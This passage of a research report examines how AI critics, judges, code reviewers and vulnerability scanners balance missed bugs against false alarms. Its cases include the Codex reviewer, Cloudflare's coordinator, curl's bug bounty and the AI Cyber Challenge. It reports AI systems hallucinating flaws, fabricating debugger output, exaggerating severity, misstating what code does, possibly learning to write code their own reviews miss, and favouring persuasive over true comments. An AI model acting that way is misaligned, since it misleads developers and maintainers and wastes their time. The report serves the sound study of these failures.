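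Two of the debates illustrate the difference. In the first, the program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total, which is the sum of the sizes of all its branches. The program rejected totals smaller than the number of nodes, but the smallest possible total is larger than the number of nodes. The judge at first accepted the program after tracing the examples in the problem statement. When the critic explained the true minimum, the judge tried three nodes and a total of 3, which neither debater had tested. The program built a tree with a total of 5 instead of answering that no such tree exists, so the judge rejected it.

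In the second, the critic correctly objected that a program gives the wrong answer when its input is 0. The gpt-oss judge replied that the program treats 0 as a special case and prints 1, as it should. The program contains no such case and prints 4. The critic also wrongly claimed that the program would print 0.

The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because both failed in the same two pairs. A judge could gain from a better critic just by copying its verdicts, and in the three successful pairs the judges were about as accurate as their critics. Checking matters most when the critic is wrong, because a judge that copied would repeat every false alarm. On the ARC puzzles, critics faulted three right answers, but the judges rejected only one right answer after full debates, so they must have overruled at least two of those objections.

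### Rebuttals add little

The judges did just as well when they saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement as when they saw the full debate. In the three pairs that gained, the judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of problems. In the first pair, full debate used about twice as many tokens and had a slightly lower macro-F1 (0.833 against 0.846), though the difference was not significant.

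Replacing the critic with a second proposer did not help the judge either. When two models each wrote and defended a solution, the judge's macro-F1 did not change significantly in the first pair and fell by 5.6 points in the smaller Qwen pair.

In that smaller pair, the later speeches did change the judge's verdicts, from reject to accept on 104 solutions and from accept to reject on 28. False alarms fell from 11.4% to 7.5% of all answers, but misses rose from 11.1% to 14.9%. The judge's d′ stayed at about 1.4, so the rebuttals made it more lenient but no better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

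### How far the results reach

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs of models is a small sample for a general rule about when debate helps. The two null results rule out only gains above roughly 3 to 5 points. The experiment shows that a critic that is free to agree can help without causing more false alarms. But it had no condition in which the critic was forced to disagree, so it doesn't show how many false alarms that would have caused on the same problems.

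No one trained a model on the judges' verdicts, either. A proposer trained that way might learn to write errors that the critic overlooks, and a critic might learn which false objections the judge accepts. The critics that showed the low rate of invented flaws were not rewarded for winning.

A program can check the answers to all the problems, but the answer key can still be wrong. In the researchers' earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong solutions after a debate, against 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues blame faulty tests and task descriptions. One task asked for a list of dates including both the first and last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test required nine. A judge that accepted a program producing ten dates would seem to have missed an error.

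### Objections that carry their own evidence

The judges in these debates had to decide for themselves whether to check an objection. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose counting an objection only if it comes with a "witness", meaning evidence that a judge with limited time and skill can check. A witness might be a counterexample, a failed test or one false step in a calculation, and the judge needs only a small part of the answer to check it.

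Their protocol ranks models at mathematics without an answer key. One model writes a question and another answers it, and the first then accepts the answer or objects. If it objects, the two can debate the point, and a panel of other models rules on it. Unless the panel is unanimous, people decide. The rules for spurious objections are explicit:

- An objection to an error that doesn't exist fails.
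- An objection that is true but concerns only notation or presentation also fails.
- If the answer is wrong but the critic has misdiagnosed the problem, the objection fails.
- If a critique contains one real error and one invented one, it succeeds.

DeepSeek's meta-verifier would halve the reward in the last case, while here the invented error costs nothing.

Eight models took part, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and critics objected to 618 of 1,819 answers. The panels upheld 566 of the objections, rejected 10 and referred 44 to people. (These figures add up to 620, so at least one is slightly off.) About 92% of the objections succeeded without human help. The rate was high partly because several of the models were weak and gave many wrong answers. GPT-5.4, which Marro and colleagues used in place of an answer key, judged only 16% of GPT-3.5's answers correct.

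The scoring still rewards objecting. A critic loses whether it accepts an answer or raises an objection that fails. In the terms used at the start, the penalty c is zero, so a critic that cared only about its score would always object. It would do even better to raise an objection that nobody could settle, because the protocol would leave that exchange out of the scoring instead of counting it as a loss. The critics nevertheless accepted about two thirds of the answers, perhaps because nobody had trained them to win. Marro and colleagues allow the judges to reject a critique for making too many claims, but this doesn't discourage a critic from making one doubtful claim about every answer.

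The protocol also lets a critic object that an answer omits steps needed to check it. This objection is sometimes fair, but permitting it also allows the excessive strictness that Kong and colleagues found in GPT-5.5's rejections of valid proofs.

For programs, the evidence could be an input on which a computer runs the program. Running the program on 0 would have shown that the gpt-oss judge was wrong to dismiss the objection, and running the program with the counter would have refuted the critic's claim that it prints −1. The judges' prompt had already asked for a specific input that makes the program fail, but the judges had to work out the result without running the program. Many kinds of work can't be tested this way. Marro and colleagues limit their proposal to subjects in which errors can be demonstrated briefly, and caution against using it for ethical reasoning, creative writing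 or policy analysis.

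## OpenAI's Codex reviewer: choosing precision over recall

A code reviewer can often test an objection by running the code. OpenAI's reviewer, which is part of its coding agent, Codex, does this. It reviews every pull request (a set of proposed changes that other people check before it joins the shared code) in OpenAI's own repositories. By October 2025 it also handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

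When OpenAI built CriticGPT, it did not know how best to balance missed bugs against false alarms. In a December 2025 account, Trębacz and colleagues call its choice for the Codex reviewer "an opinionated guess". OpenAI gave up a modest amount of recall for higher precision, because people stop using a tool that is slow or noisy.

In an invented example, a noisy reviewer finds 80 of 100 bugs, but developers have grown tired of it and read only 40% of its comments, so they learn of 32 bugs. If a quieter reviewer finds only 55 but developers read 90% of its comments, they learn of about 50.

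### What a comment is worth

Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to post comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Write p for the probability that the comment is correct, S for the cost it saves if it is, V for the cost of checking it, and F for the damage done by a false alarm. The value is then p·S − V − (1 − p)·F. The developer pays V in either case, because nobody knows whether the comment is right until someone has checked it. Posting the comment is worthwhile exactly when

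p > (V + F)/(S + F).

The table applies this to some invented cases, with all costs in minutes of a developer's time.

| Comment | S | V | F | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 60 | 5 | 15 | 27% |
| Nitpick | 3 | 5 | 15 | 111% (never worth posting) |
| Ordinary bug, developers already annoyed | 60 | 5 | 60 | 54% |
| Ordinary bug that takes an hour to check | 60 | 60 | 15 | 100% |
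| Very costly bug that takes an hour to check | 600 | 60 | 15 | 12% |

Even a nitpick that is certain to be true wastes two minutes, since it saves three and takes five to check. A comment is worth posting only if it saves more time than it takes to check. OpenAI gives the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook. If checking took no time (V = 0), the rule would reduce to the earlier threshold for a critic, c/(r + c), with S as the gain r and F as the penalty c.

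Checking a comment can take an hour. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz said that several times she had thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and discovered only after an hour's work that Codex was right.

The formula treats each comment separately, which understates the harm of false alarms. A developer who has just read ten of them may ignore the next comment even if it describes a real bug. *uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025), an account of Uber's in-house reviewer, reports that engineers who see many false positives start to ignore the comments. The paper counts a comment as a false positive if it is wrong, or if it is true but doesn't matter in that place, such as a complaint about speed in code that doesn't need to be fast.

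The break-even probability also applies to the reviewer's least certain comment. A reviewer that posts every comment with more than a 27% chance of being right could be right in well over half of them, so its average precision doesn't show whether its weakest comments are worth reading.

### Context, tests and guidelines

Most earlier reviewers saw only the diff, the list of lines that a change adds or removes, and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. Suppose a new function fails when its input is an empty list. From the diff alone, this looks like a bug. A reviewer with access to the whole repository can check every call to the function and may find that none passes an empty list. If it can also run code, it can call the function with an empty list and see what happens.

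When OpenAI gave GPT-5 both kinds of access, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Changing the threshold alone could not have done both. Training the model specifically for code review improved it further. On recent changes to popular open-source projects, GPT-5 with only the diff and a default prompt made many important comments but also many false ones. The trained version, GPT-5-Codex, was less likely to make wrong or unimportant comments.

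People judged these comments, and Trębacz acknowledged that even the very experienced engineers OpenAI hired struggled to tell whether a comment was correct when the code was not their own. CriticGPT's contractors had the same trouble with bugs that nobody had planted.

OpenAI also varied how much computation the reviewer could use. Even on a small budget, it found a large share of the serious bugs that earlier reviews had identified and people had confirmed. A larger budget mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms. The test included only known bugs, so it can't show whether the larger budget also led to valid new findings.

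Users can adjust the threshold through written guidelines, either in their request or in a file called AGENTS.md that applies to all or part of a project. Trębacz and colleagues tested guidelines ranging from reporting only the most certain and serious faults to listing everything the reviewer could find, and the broader guidelines raised recall but lowered precision. In CriticGPT, a numerical bonus for each objection controlled the same trade-off. Written guidelines can be more specific, for example by asking for more scrutiny of a team's payment code than of its experiments. Anthropic's sample instructions for a similar reviewer reserve the label "Important" for serious faults, such as broken behaviour or leaked data, and allow at most five nitpicks per review.

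*OpenCodeReview* (2026) measures this trade-off, though it tests its own system on its own benchmark. That system had precision of 25% to 38% and recall of 12% to 20%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached 23% to 29% recall with two of the models tested, but its precision was only 7% or 8%. These precision figures are probably too low for every system, because a comment counts as correct only if it matches a problem on the benchmark's list. Some of OpenCodeReview's precision comes from a filter that discards a comment only if the diff directly contradicts it. The filter keeps comments that the diff can neither confirm nor contradict, such as those that depend on code outside the diff.

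### Reviewers for training and reviewers for people

OpenAI also uses automated checks as a reward when training models to write code. Trębacz and colleagues argue that over-sensitivity is acceptable in these checks but not in a reviewer whose comments people read. The training checks are meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, and they can use extra information about the task's requirements. A deployed reviewer has to infer a developer's intent from incomplete descriptions and changing conventions, and it must keep the developer's trust.

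The value formula supports part of this argument. No person reads the objections during training, so V is zero and there is no trust to lose. With S = 60 and F = 5, the break-even probability is then about 8%.

But F may not be small in training, where a false alarm teaches the model something untrue. According to the formula in *Checking the Checkers*, random misses and random false alarms weaken the learning signal equally, so a checker with 5% misses and 30% false alarms is no better than one with the rates reversed. Any argument for an over-sensitive checker must therefore depend on mistakes that are not random. The model can learn to write a kind of bug that the checker always misses, and it learns to avoid a kind of harmless code that the checker always objects to. OpenAI evidently considers learning to write the bug worse, but reports no experiment that compares the two.

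OpenAI warns that a model optimised too strongly for an over-sensitive reward may produce overly cautious or stylised work that frustrates users. For example, a checker that penalises missing error handling everywhere could train a model to add it to every line. OpenAI therefore treats the human-facing reviewer as a separate task in training.

The same underlying model writes the code and reviews it. Trębacz warned that it might learn to write code that its own reviews don't fault.

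### What an accepted comment proves

Inside OpenAI, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote on its own, and 46% of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53% for comments on code written by people. More than 80% of reactions to its comments are positive.

Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates for the two kinds of code as a sign that the reviewer still works on Codex's own output, though they acknowledge that the two sets of changes differ. But errors that Codex makes and then misses as a reviewer don't affect the rate, because they produce no comment to accept or ignore. In the test with known bugs, the reviewer found fewer in Codex-written code than in human-written code, and its performance on Codex-written code fell faster as its budget shrank.

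The 52.7% figure is also not the reviewer's precision. An author may ignore a valid comment because the bug is unlikely to matter or because someone else will fix it later. An author may also change correct code to satisfy a false comment, particularly when the change is easy, and Codex often helps make it. Bond and Ketkar (2026) argue in *Building uReview, Uber's Multi-Agent Code Review Engine* that accuracy matters more when coding agents read the reviews. Many models give way to confident objections, so an agent could introduce a bug in response to a false comment that nobody has checked.

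Even a change to the line a reviewer commented on is weak evidence that the problem was fixed. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, describes a function that should reject quantities of zero or less but accepts −3. A programmer reformats the line, and the review platform marks the comment as outdated although the function behaves as before. A later change rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. In a simulation with small Python programs, a rule that treated outdated comments as resolved was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the problem remained. That rate applies only to these artificial histories, but the same mistake could happen in any project.

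Uber measures acceptance differently, by running its reviewer five more times on the final code and counting a comment as addressed if no run produces a similar one. By this measure, developers address about 65% of comments. But a comment about a hallucinated flaw can count as addressed even if the code hasn't changed. If the reviewer has a 10% chance of hallucinating a particular flaw in each run, all five runs will omit it 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Roy Choudhary and colleagues compare the 65% with 51% for human comments, but the human figure comes from internal audits and includes only comments that the code's author considered to be about bugs.

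Acceptance is a better guide to nitpicks, because whether a correct comment is worth making depends largely on whether developers care about it. *BitsAI-CR* (2025), on a reviewer used at ByteDance, describes removing rules whose comments were correct but seldom led anyone to change the flagged lines. Uber similarly suppresses whole categories of comments that its engineers have rated poorly, such as those on readability and style.

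Some companies go further and select comments by predicted acceptance. Atlassian ranks its reviewer's comments with a model optimised for the share that lead to a code change, which it treats as similar to precision. Rewarding a reviewer this way encourages comments that are persuasive or easy to act on, whether or not they are true. Trębacz suggested using deployment data as a training signal, but warned that relying on it could favour what is easy to measure over what matters most.

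### Cloudflare's specialists and coordinator

While OpenAI trained a model to be selective, the internet company Cloudflare built a selective reviewer from general-purpose models and instructions. Cloudflare first gave one model a diff and asked it to find bugs. The model made vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that didn't exist, and advised adding error handling to functions that already had it.

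Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the replacement:

1. Up to seven specialist reviewers examine a change, each for one concern, such as security, performance or documentation. Small changes get fewer reviewers.
2. Each specialist labels its findings as critical, warning or suggestion.
3. A coordinator, which runs on a stronger model, merges duplicates and drops nitpicks, speculation and false positives. If it is unsure about a finding, it reads the source code.
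4. The coordinator approves the change, approves it with comments, withdraws an earlier approval, or blocks the change.

Each specialist reviewer's prompt lists things not to report. The security reviewer must not report risks that depend on unlikely conditions, suggest extra protection where existing defences are adequate, or report problems in code the change doesn't affect. Cloudflare found these exclusions more valuable than any other part of the prompts.

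Like DeepSeek's meta-verifier, the coordinator checks objections that other models have raised, but it also has to judge whether a true objection matters. Its rules favour approval, so a single warning doesn't stop an otherwise sound change. Developers can close a finding by replying "won't fix". If they reply "I disagree", the coordinator reviews their reasons and either withdraws the finding or argues for it.

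In its first month the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 changes and reported 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 per review. Some findings are repeats, because the system reports an unfixed problem again each time it reviews the same change. In the breakdown by specialist, about 55% of the findings were suggestions and 5% were critical.

Engineers can override the system by writing "break glass", and they did so 288 times, or for 0.6% of changes. This is a weak measure of false alarms because only engineers whose change is blocked have much reason to override. The relevant denominator is the number of blocked changes, which Cloudflare doesn't give. An engineer may also find it quicker to satisfy a mistaken objection than to override it. The low number of findings shows restraint, but the system's precision can't be known without checking how many of those findings were valid.

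### How often developers act on AI comments

OpenAI, Uber and Cloudflare were describing their own products. Independent researchers have studied public GitHub projects, where anyone can read the comments and replies.

*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examines tools built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now obsolete. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects, up to November 2025. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) follows 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers, including Codex. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) covers developers' replies to CodeRabbit, another commercial reviewer, and includes 31,073 pairs of reviews and replies, according to *CRJudgeBench* (2026).

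| Study | What counted as acceptance | AI reviewers | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | A later change dealt with the comment | 0.9% to 19.2%, depending on the tool | 60% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The project adopted the suggested code | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* | The developer did not reject the review | 43.7% | – |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the discussion as resolved | Codex 54.8%, Cursor 67.2%, Copilot 72.9% | – |

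The rates differ so much partly because they are defined differently. Marking a discussion as resolved takes one click and may mean only that the developer wants to close it. Adopting the suggested code is a much stricter test, since it doesn't count cases where the developer fixes the problem in another way.

The result for Codex is close to OpenAI's own 52.7%, although the two measure different things. It is also the lowest of the three, even though Codex was designed to be precise. But about 89% of the Codex comments that developers resolved concerned functional defects, compared with 18% for Copilot, which often commented on documentation or alternative approaches. A developer can accept a small documentation fix with little thought, so Copilot's higher rate doesn't show that its comments were more often valid.

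Developers' stated reasons are more informative than the rates. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions in which a developer had replied.

- In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved.
- In 112, the developer explained that the code was intentional, as when one wanted a program to stop with an error instead of handling a missing value.
- In 67, the comment was wrong. One of these complained about the grammar of a message that was already correct.
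- In 12, the AI reviewer had overlooked an existing fix, once only four lines above.

Developers dismissed just 11 comments outright as low-value, and one of those replies gave the paper its title. But only about 7% of unresolved comments received any reply. Developers can easily ignore a nitpick without replying, so the sample probably underrepresents nitpicks.

For CodeRabbit, false positives accounted for 43.3% of rejections and intended design trade-offs for another 23.7%. Developers rejected 56.3% of the reviews, so they considered about 24% of all the reviews in the sample false alarms. The share of invalid suggestions had fallen since the product's release, while conflicts with a project's own practices had become more common. Repository access can't fully prevent these conflicts if nobody wrote down the reason for a design.

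Zhong and colleagues examined a sample of rejected AI suggestions that had received a reply and found that 28.7% were incorrect and 16.4% were unnecessary. In another 24.0%, the developer had made a different fix, so the suggestion may well have pointed to a real problem. Counting every unadopted suggestion as spurious would therefore greatly exaggerate the number of false alarms.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) links noisy comments to abandoned pull requests. Developers merged 45.2% of the requests that only automated tools had reviewed, compared with 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. Of the 98 abandoned requests with only automated reviews, 60.2% had mostly noisy comments, judged by counting keywords such as those for crashes or security problems. But the researchers didn't measure noise in merged requests, so it's unclear whether abandoned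 requests had more of it. People may also have left unpromising requests to the tools, which would help explain the gap in merge rates.

Developers can accept most of an AI reviewer's comments and still take longer to finish their work. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers at one company accepted 73.8% of an AI reviewer's comments, but the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the company introduced the tool. In one project the time fell by about half, so the tool may not have caused the overall rise. But checking comments takes time, which acceptance rates don't measure.

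### What a quiet reviewer misses

A precise reviewer more often leaves no comments. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because a team could treat such a review as a guarantee that the code is safe. They report that fewer merged changes now need later bug fixes, which suggests that the reviewer catches more errors than developers miss by over-relying on it.

The trade-off may be worse for work unlike the code the reviewer was trained on. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares AI reviewers on instruction files, the documents that tell coding agents how to work in a project. All of them missed nearly everything human reviewers had flagged, and Codex caught the least. About 32% of its reviews were single-sentence dismissals that didn't discuss the instructions, so the study attributes Codex's low recall to a lack of effort, not ability.

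Reviewers that commented more were not reliable either. The coding agent OpenCode praised one file for distinguishing the correct folder from an older one, but a human reviewer had pointed out that the older folder did not exist.

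## Paying for bug reports: the curl bounty and the AI Cyber Challenge

In a bug bounty, an organisation pays outsiders who report security flaws in its software, so every report could earn money, whereas a code reviewer like Codex earns nothing for leaving a comment. The software project curl ran a bounty with a weak penalty for false reports. The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, included an explicit penalty in its scoring.

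curl is a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet. In *The pressure* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion.

### How the bounty worked

The bounty opened in April 2019 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. curl's security team decided whether each report described a real vulnerability. Rewards ran from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk by Stenberg. Stenberg blamed the top reward for reporters calling every flaw critical.

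If the team closed a report as "not applicable", HackerOne lowered the reporter's reputation score. That might worry an established researcher, but a newcomer could open another account.

The penalty was so small that, apart from the work of producing a report, even a slight chance of being right was enough to justify one from the start. That work held people back. If it costs k, the reward is R and a false report carries no penalty, reporting is worthwhile when the chance of success exceeds k/R. To use invented costs, suppose a report takes ten hours, which the reporter values at $250. For a $500 reward, the chance must be above 50%. If a chatbot cuts the cost to $5, anything above 1% is enough.

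People typically produced these reports by asking a chatbot to find a flaw and submitting its answer. The reward went to them, so the bounty gave the models no incentive to invent flaws. Stenberg thought many of these people believed they were helping.

### An overflow that did not exist

The first such reports reached curl in late 2023. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg describes one that arrived on 28 December. Its sender, who had a decent reputation on HackerOne, claimed that curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections, could write past the end of a reserved area of memory. The report was in good English and proposed a fix.

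Within nineteen minutes, Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the flaw. He asked where exactly the overflow would happen. The replies contained more hallucinations, and he closed the report that afternoon after asking several more questions. He could not be sure that a language model had written the replies, though they showed several signs of it.

A reader of his post suggested what had gone wrong. The code used a copying function with a bad reputation, but checks around it kept the copied text within bounds. The report had picked out a suspicious pattern without following the logic that made it safe. (The WebSocket code was also experimental and outside the bounty, so even a real flaw there would have earned nothing.)

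Later reports included fabricated evidence. One from May 2025 described an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a newer web protocol, and included output from a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs. The function cited as the cause did not exist, and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report.

### How many reports were right

Most reports were already wrong before chatbots arrived. The figures below come from Stenberg's posts, except the last row, which comes from *Nödrop*, an article in the Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen. The first two periods overlap.

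| Period | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Two years to spring 2022 | 13% (17 of 129) | – |
| Start of the bounty to January 2024 | 15% (64 of 415) | 19% (77 of 415) |
| 2025 | under 5% | – |
| 2026, after the bounty | 15–16% | 30% |

In the early years the team could dismiss most bad reports quickly, but plausible ones took longer. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimates that each report occupied three or four people for half an hour, and sometimes for as long as three hours. Each report therefore took at least an hour and a half of work, and sometimes as much as twelve. At a valid rate of 5%, the team handled 19 invalid reports for each vulnerability, which took at least 28 hours in total. Some of the team had only three hours a week for curl.

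Obvious AI output explains only part of the 2025 fall in the share of valid reports. By July, Stenberg classed about 20% of that year's submissions as "AI slop". Removing all of them would have raised the valid share only from about 5% to 6%. He suspected AI had also misled many of the other reporters, who hid their use of it better. He also thought researchers might already have found the easy flaws during the bounty's first five years.

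### What curl tried

In May 2025 Stenberg announced that every reporter would have to say whether they had used AI, and that curl would immediately ban anyone who sent slop. In the announcement, quoted by Willison (2025), he said curl had not yet received a valid report made with AI help. Reporters admitted to using AI three or four times, then stopped admitting it. Public ridicule helped a little, but banned users could come back under new names.

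People often suggested that curl charge a fee and refund it for valid reports. A report would then be worth submitting if its chance of being valid exceeded c/(r + c), where c is the fee and r is the reward. For a $20 fee, that threshold is only about 4% with a $500 reward and 0.2% with a $10,000 one. The fee might still deter people unwilling to pay anything for an unlikely reward. Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments are hard to manage and a fee would also deter people with real findings.

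curl stopped paying on 31 January 2026. The bounty had by then produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000, so it had been useful as well as exhausting.

The effect of ending the bounty is hard to isolate. On 4 February, Stenberg wrote that early data suggested it might make little difference. Later that month he reported that the flood of reports had largely stopped, but curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and some reporters may not have known where to go. On 1 March, curl began accepting reports on HackerOne again, still without rewards.

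Money probably attracted some of curl's false reports, but judging by other projects, it was neither enough to cause a flood nor necessary for one. HackerOne's figures showed no comparable rise in reports for Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties. At Stenberg's talk, an audience member described a 600% increase in reports at a project that had never paid for them.

### Better reports in 2026

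Skilled use of AI was already producing valid findings. By February 2026, Stenberg had used AI tools to find more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed. The tools could detect, for example, a comment that described something the code did not do.

The reports from outsiders then improved sharply. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that invented flaws had practically disappeared since the spring, although all the hundreds of reports in recent months had involved AI. Many came with a reproducer, a small test that triggers the problem. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), he writes that curl's October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including one serious enough to bring the release forward by a few weeks.

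Ending the bounty probably did not cause the change. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg credits better tools, and maintainers of several other projects confirm the same trend. The total workload did not fall, because the team was receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate, and good reports take longer to handle.

The remaining false claims are mostly about severity. @IT (2026), a Japanese technology site, describes a May scan of curl by Anthropic's model Mythos. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's team accepted one as a minor flaw. The others were an ordinary bug and three limitations that curl's documentation already described.

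A larger sample followed in November. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, goes through 45 claimed vulnerabilities from a free scanning service that Anthropic offers to open-source projects:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all minor.
- 36 were real bugs but not vulnerabilities.
- 3 were not bugs at all.
- 1 had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

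Only four of the 45 reports (9%) described a problem that didn't exist, while 80% exaggerated the importance of a real one. About 43% of all reports earlier in the year had described ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. The comparison is a little unfair to the scanner, because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a minor vulnerability. Still, curl paid nothing for these findings, so a model can exaggerate even when there is no bounty.

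A scanner that reports nothing can also be wrong. In *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, a vendor's account of its own product, Fort (2026) says that his company's system found six confirmed vulnerabilities in curl days after Mythos and an OpenAI scanner had found none.

### The AI Cyber Challenge's scoring rule

Seven autonomous systems competed in the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). They spent about 143 hours looking for flaws in 53 software projects and repairing them, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition. Their developers could not intervene. DARPA (2025) called it an $8.5 million final.

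A system reported a flaw by submitting a "proof of vulnerability", an input that makes the program crash. The organisers ran it. In the scoring guide, AIxCC (2025) gives 2 points for a proof that reproducibly causes a crash and 6 for a patch that removes a flaw without breaking the program, with both values shrinking to half by the deadline. The organisers then multiplied a system's total for each project by

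1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of its counted submissions that were accurate. A proof that caused no crash counted as inaccurate, as did a patch that fixed nothing. A repeated proof of the same flaw had no effect on r, provided it worked.

Suppose four systems each prove four flaws in a project, worth 8 points in total before any deduction for lateness, and differ only in how many worthless proofs they also submit. Submitting one more proof raises the expected score only if its chance of working exceeds the figure in the last column.

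| Accurate | Inaccurate | r | Multiplier | Score | Break-even chance for one more proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.998 | 7.99 | 4% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.938 | 7.50 | 11% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.20 | 0.590 | 4.72 | 8% |
| 4 | 76 | 0.05 | 0.185 | 1.48 | 2% |

The accurate system in the first row loses almost none of its points, while the system in the third row, which is right only one time in five, loses about 41%. But the penalty for one more mistake is small. In the second row, where half the submissions are already wrong, another failed proof lowers the score by 0.26 points, while a successful one raises it by 2.11. Submitting therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of success is above 11%. If that system had also patched its four flaws and made four more worthless submissions, this threshold would rise to about 18%, because the multiplier also applies to the points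 for patches.

The guide set a harsher penalty for wrong claims about which patch fixed which flaw. A system could earn extra points for a correct pairing but lost the same number for a wrong one. A wrong pairing also lowered r, so making such a claim raised the expected score only when the claim was somewhat more likely to be right than wrong.

The organisers also tested the systems as judges by sending them reports of supposed vulnerabilities, some of which could be false. They awarded 1 point for a correct verdict, whether the report was true or false.

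### How finalists filtered their findings

A system could run each proof before submitting it and discard any that didn't crash the program. An invented flaw would rarely pass that test, so requiring a proof probably did more to prevent false reports than the multiplier did.

Filtering out duplicates required a different method. *AIxCC finals* (2025), a comparison of the finalists by Trail of Bits, a security company that was itself a finalist, describes how the team 42-b3yond-6ug recognised crashes with the same underlying cause. The rules did not penalise repeated proofs but counted surplus patches as inaccurate, so grouping the crashes could protect a team's score. 42-b3yond-6ug also wrote "super patches" that fixed several bugs at once.

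Patches were harder to check in advance. A patch had to stop every known way of triggering the flaw, including those rival systems submitted, so a patch that passed its maker's own test could still count as inaccurate. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that its system, which came second, found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19. The difference could reflect failed attempts or patches that the system held back.

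### Would the contest's penalty have helped curl?

The contest's formula would have done little to deter curl's worst reporters. It reduces points that a competitor has already earned, and someone who has never sent a valid report has none to lose. It also depends on competitors keeping the same identity. The finalists had worked on their systems for two years and could not come back under another name.

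The requirement for a proof that someone else can run might have helped more. A program that tried to reproduce the crash in the HTTP/3 report would have exposed the fabrication without taking up a person's time. The improvement in curl's reports is consistent with this, since working reproducers became common as invented flaws disappeared, but better tools could have caused both changes.

Comparing the two schemes can't show how much the penalty mattered, because the participants also differed. In 2025 curl was receiving reports from members of the public using chatbots, while the AI Cyber Challenge had seven funded teams whose systems could each spend up to $50,000 on language models in the final. The reports to curl then improved in 2026 with neither a reward nor a new penalty.

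Reproducing a crash also doesn't settle whether the bug endangers anyone, a question that now takes up much of curl's time. In March 2022, a reporter showed that a malicious server could send curl into an endless loop. The bug was real and easy to trigger. Stenberg decided it was not a vulnerability because it seriously affected only applications that already let transfers run forever, but the reporter disagreed.
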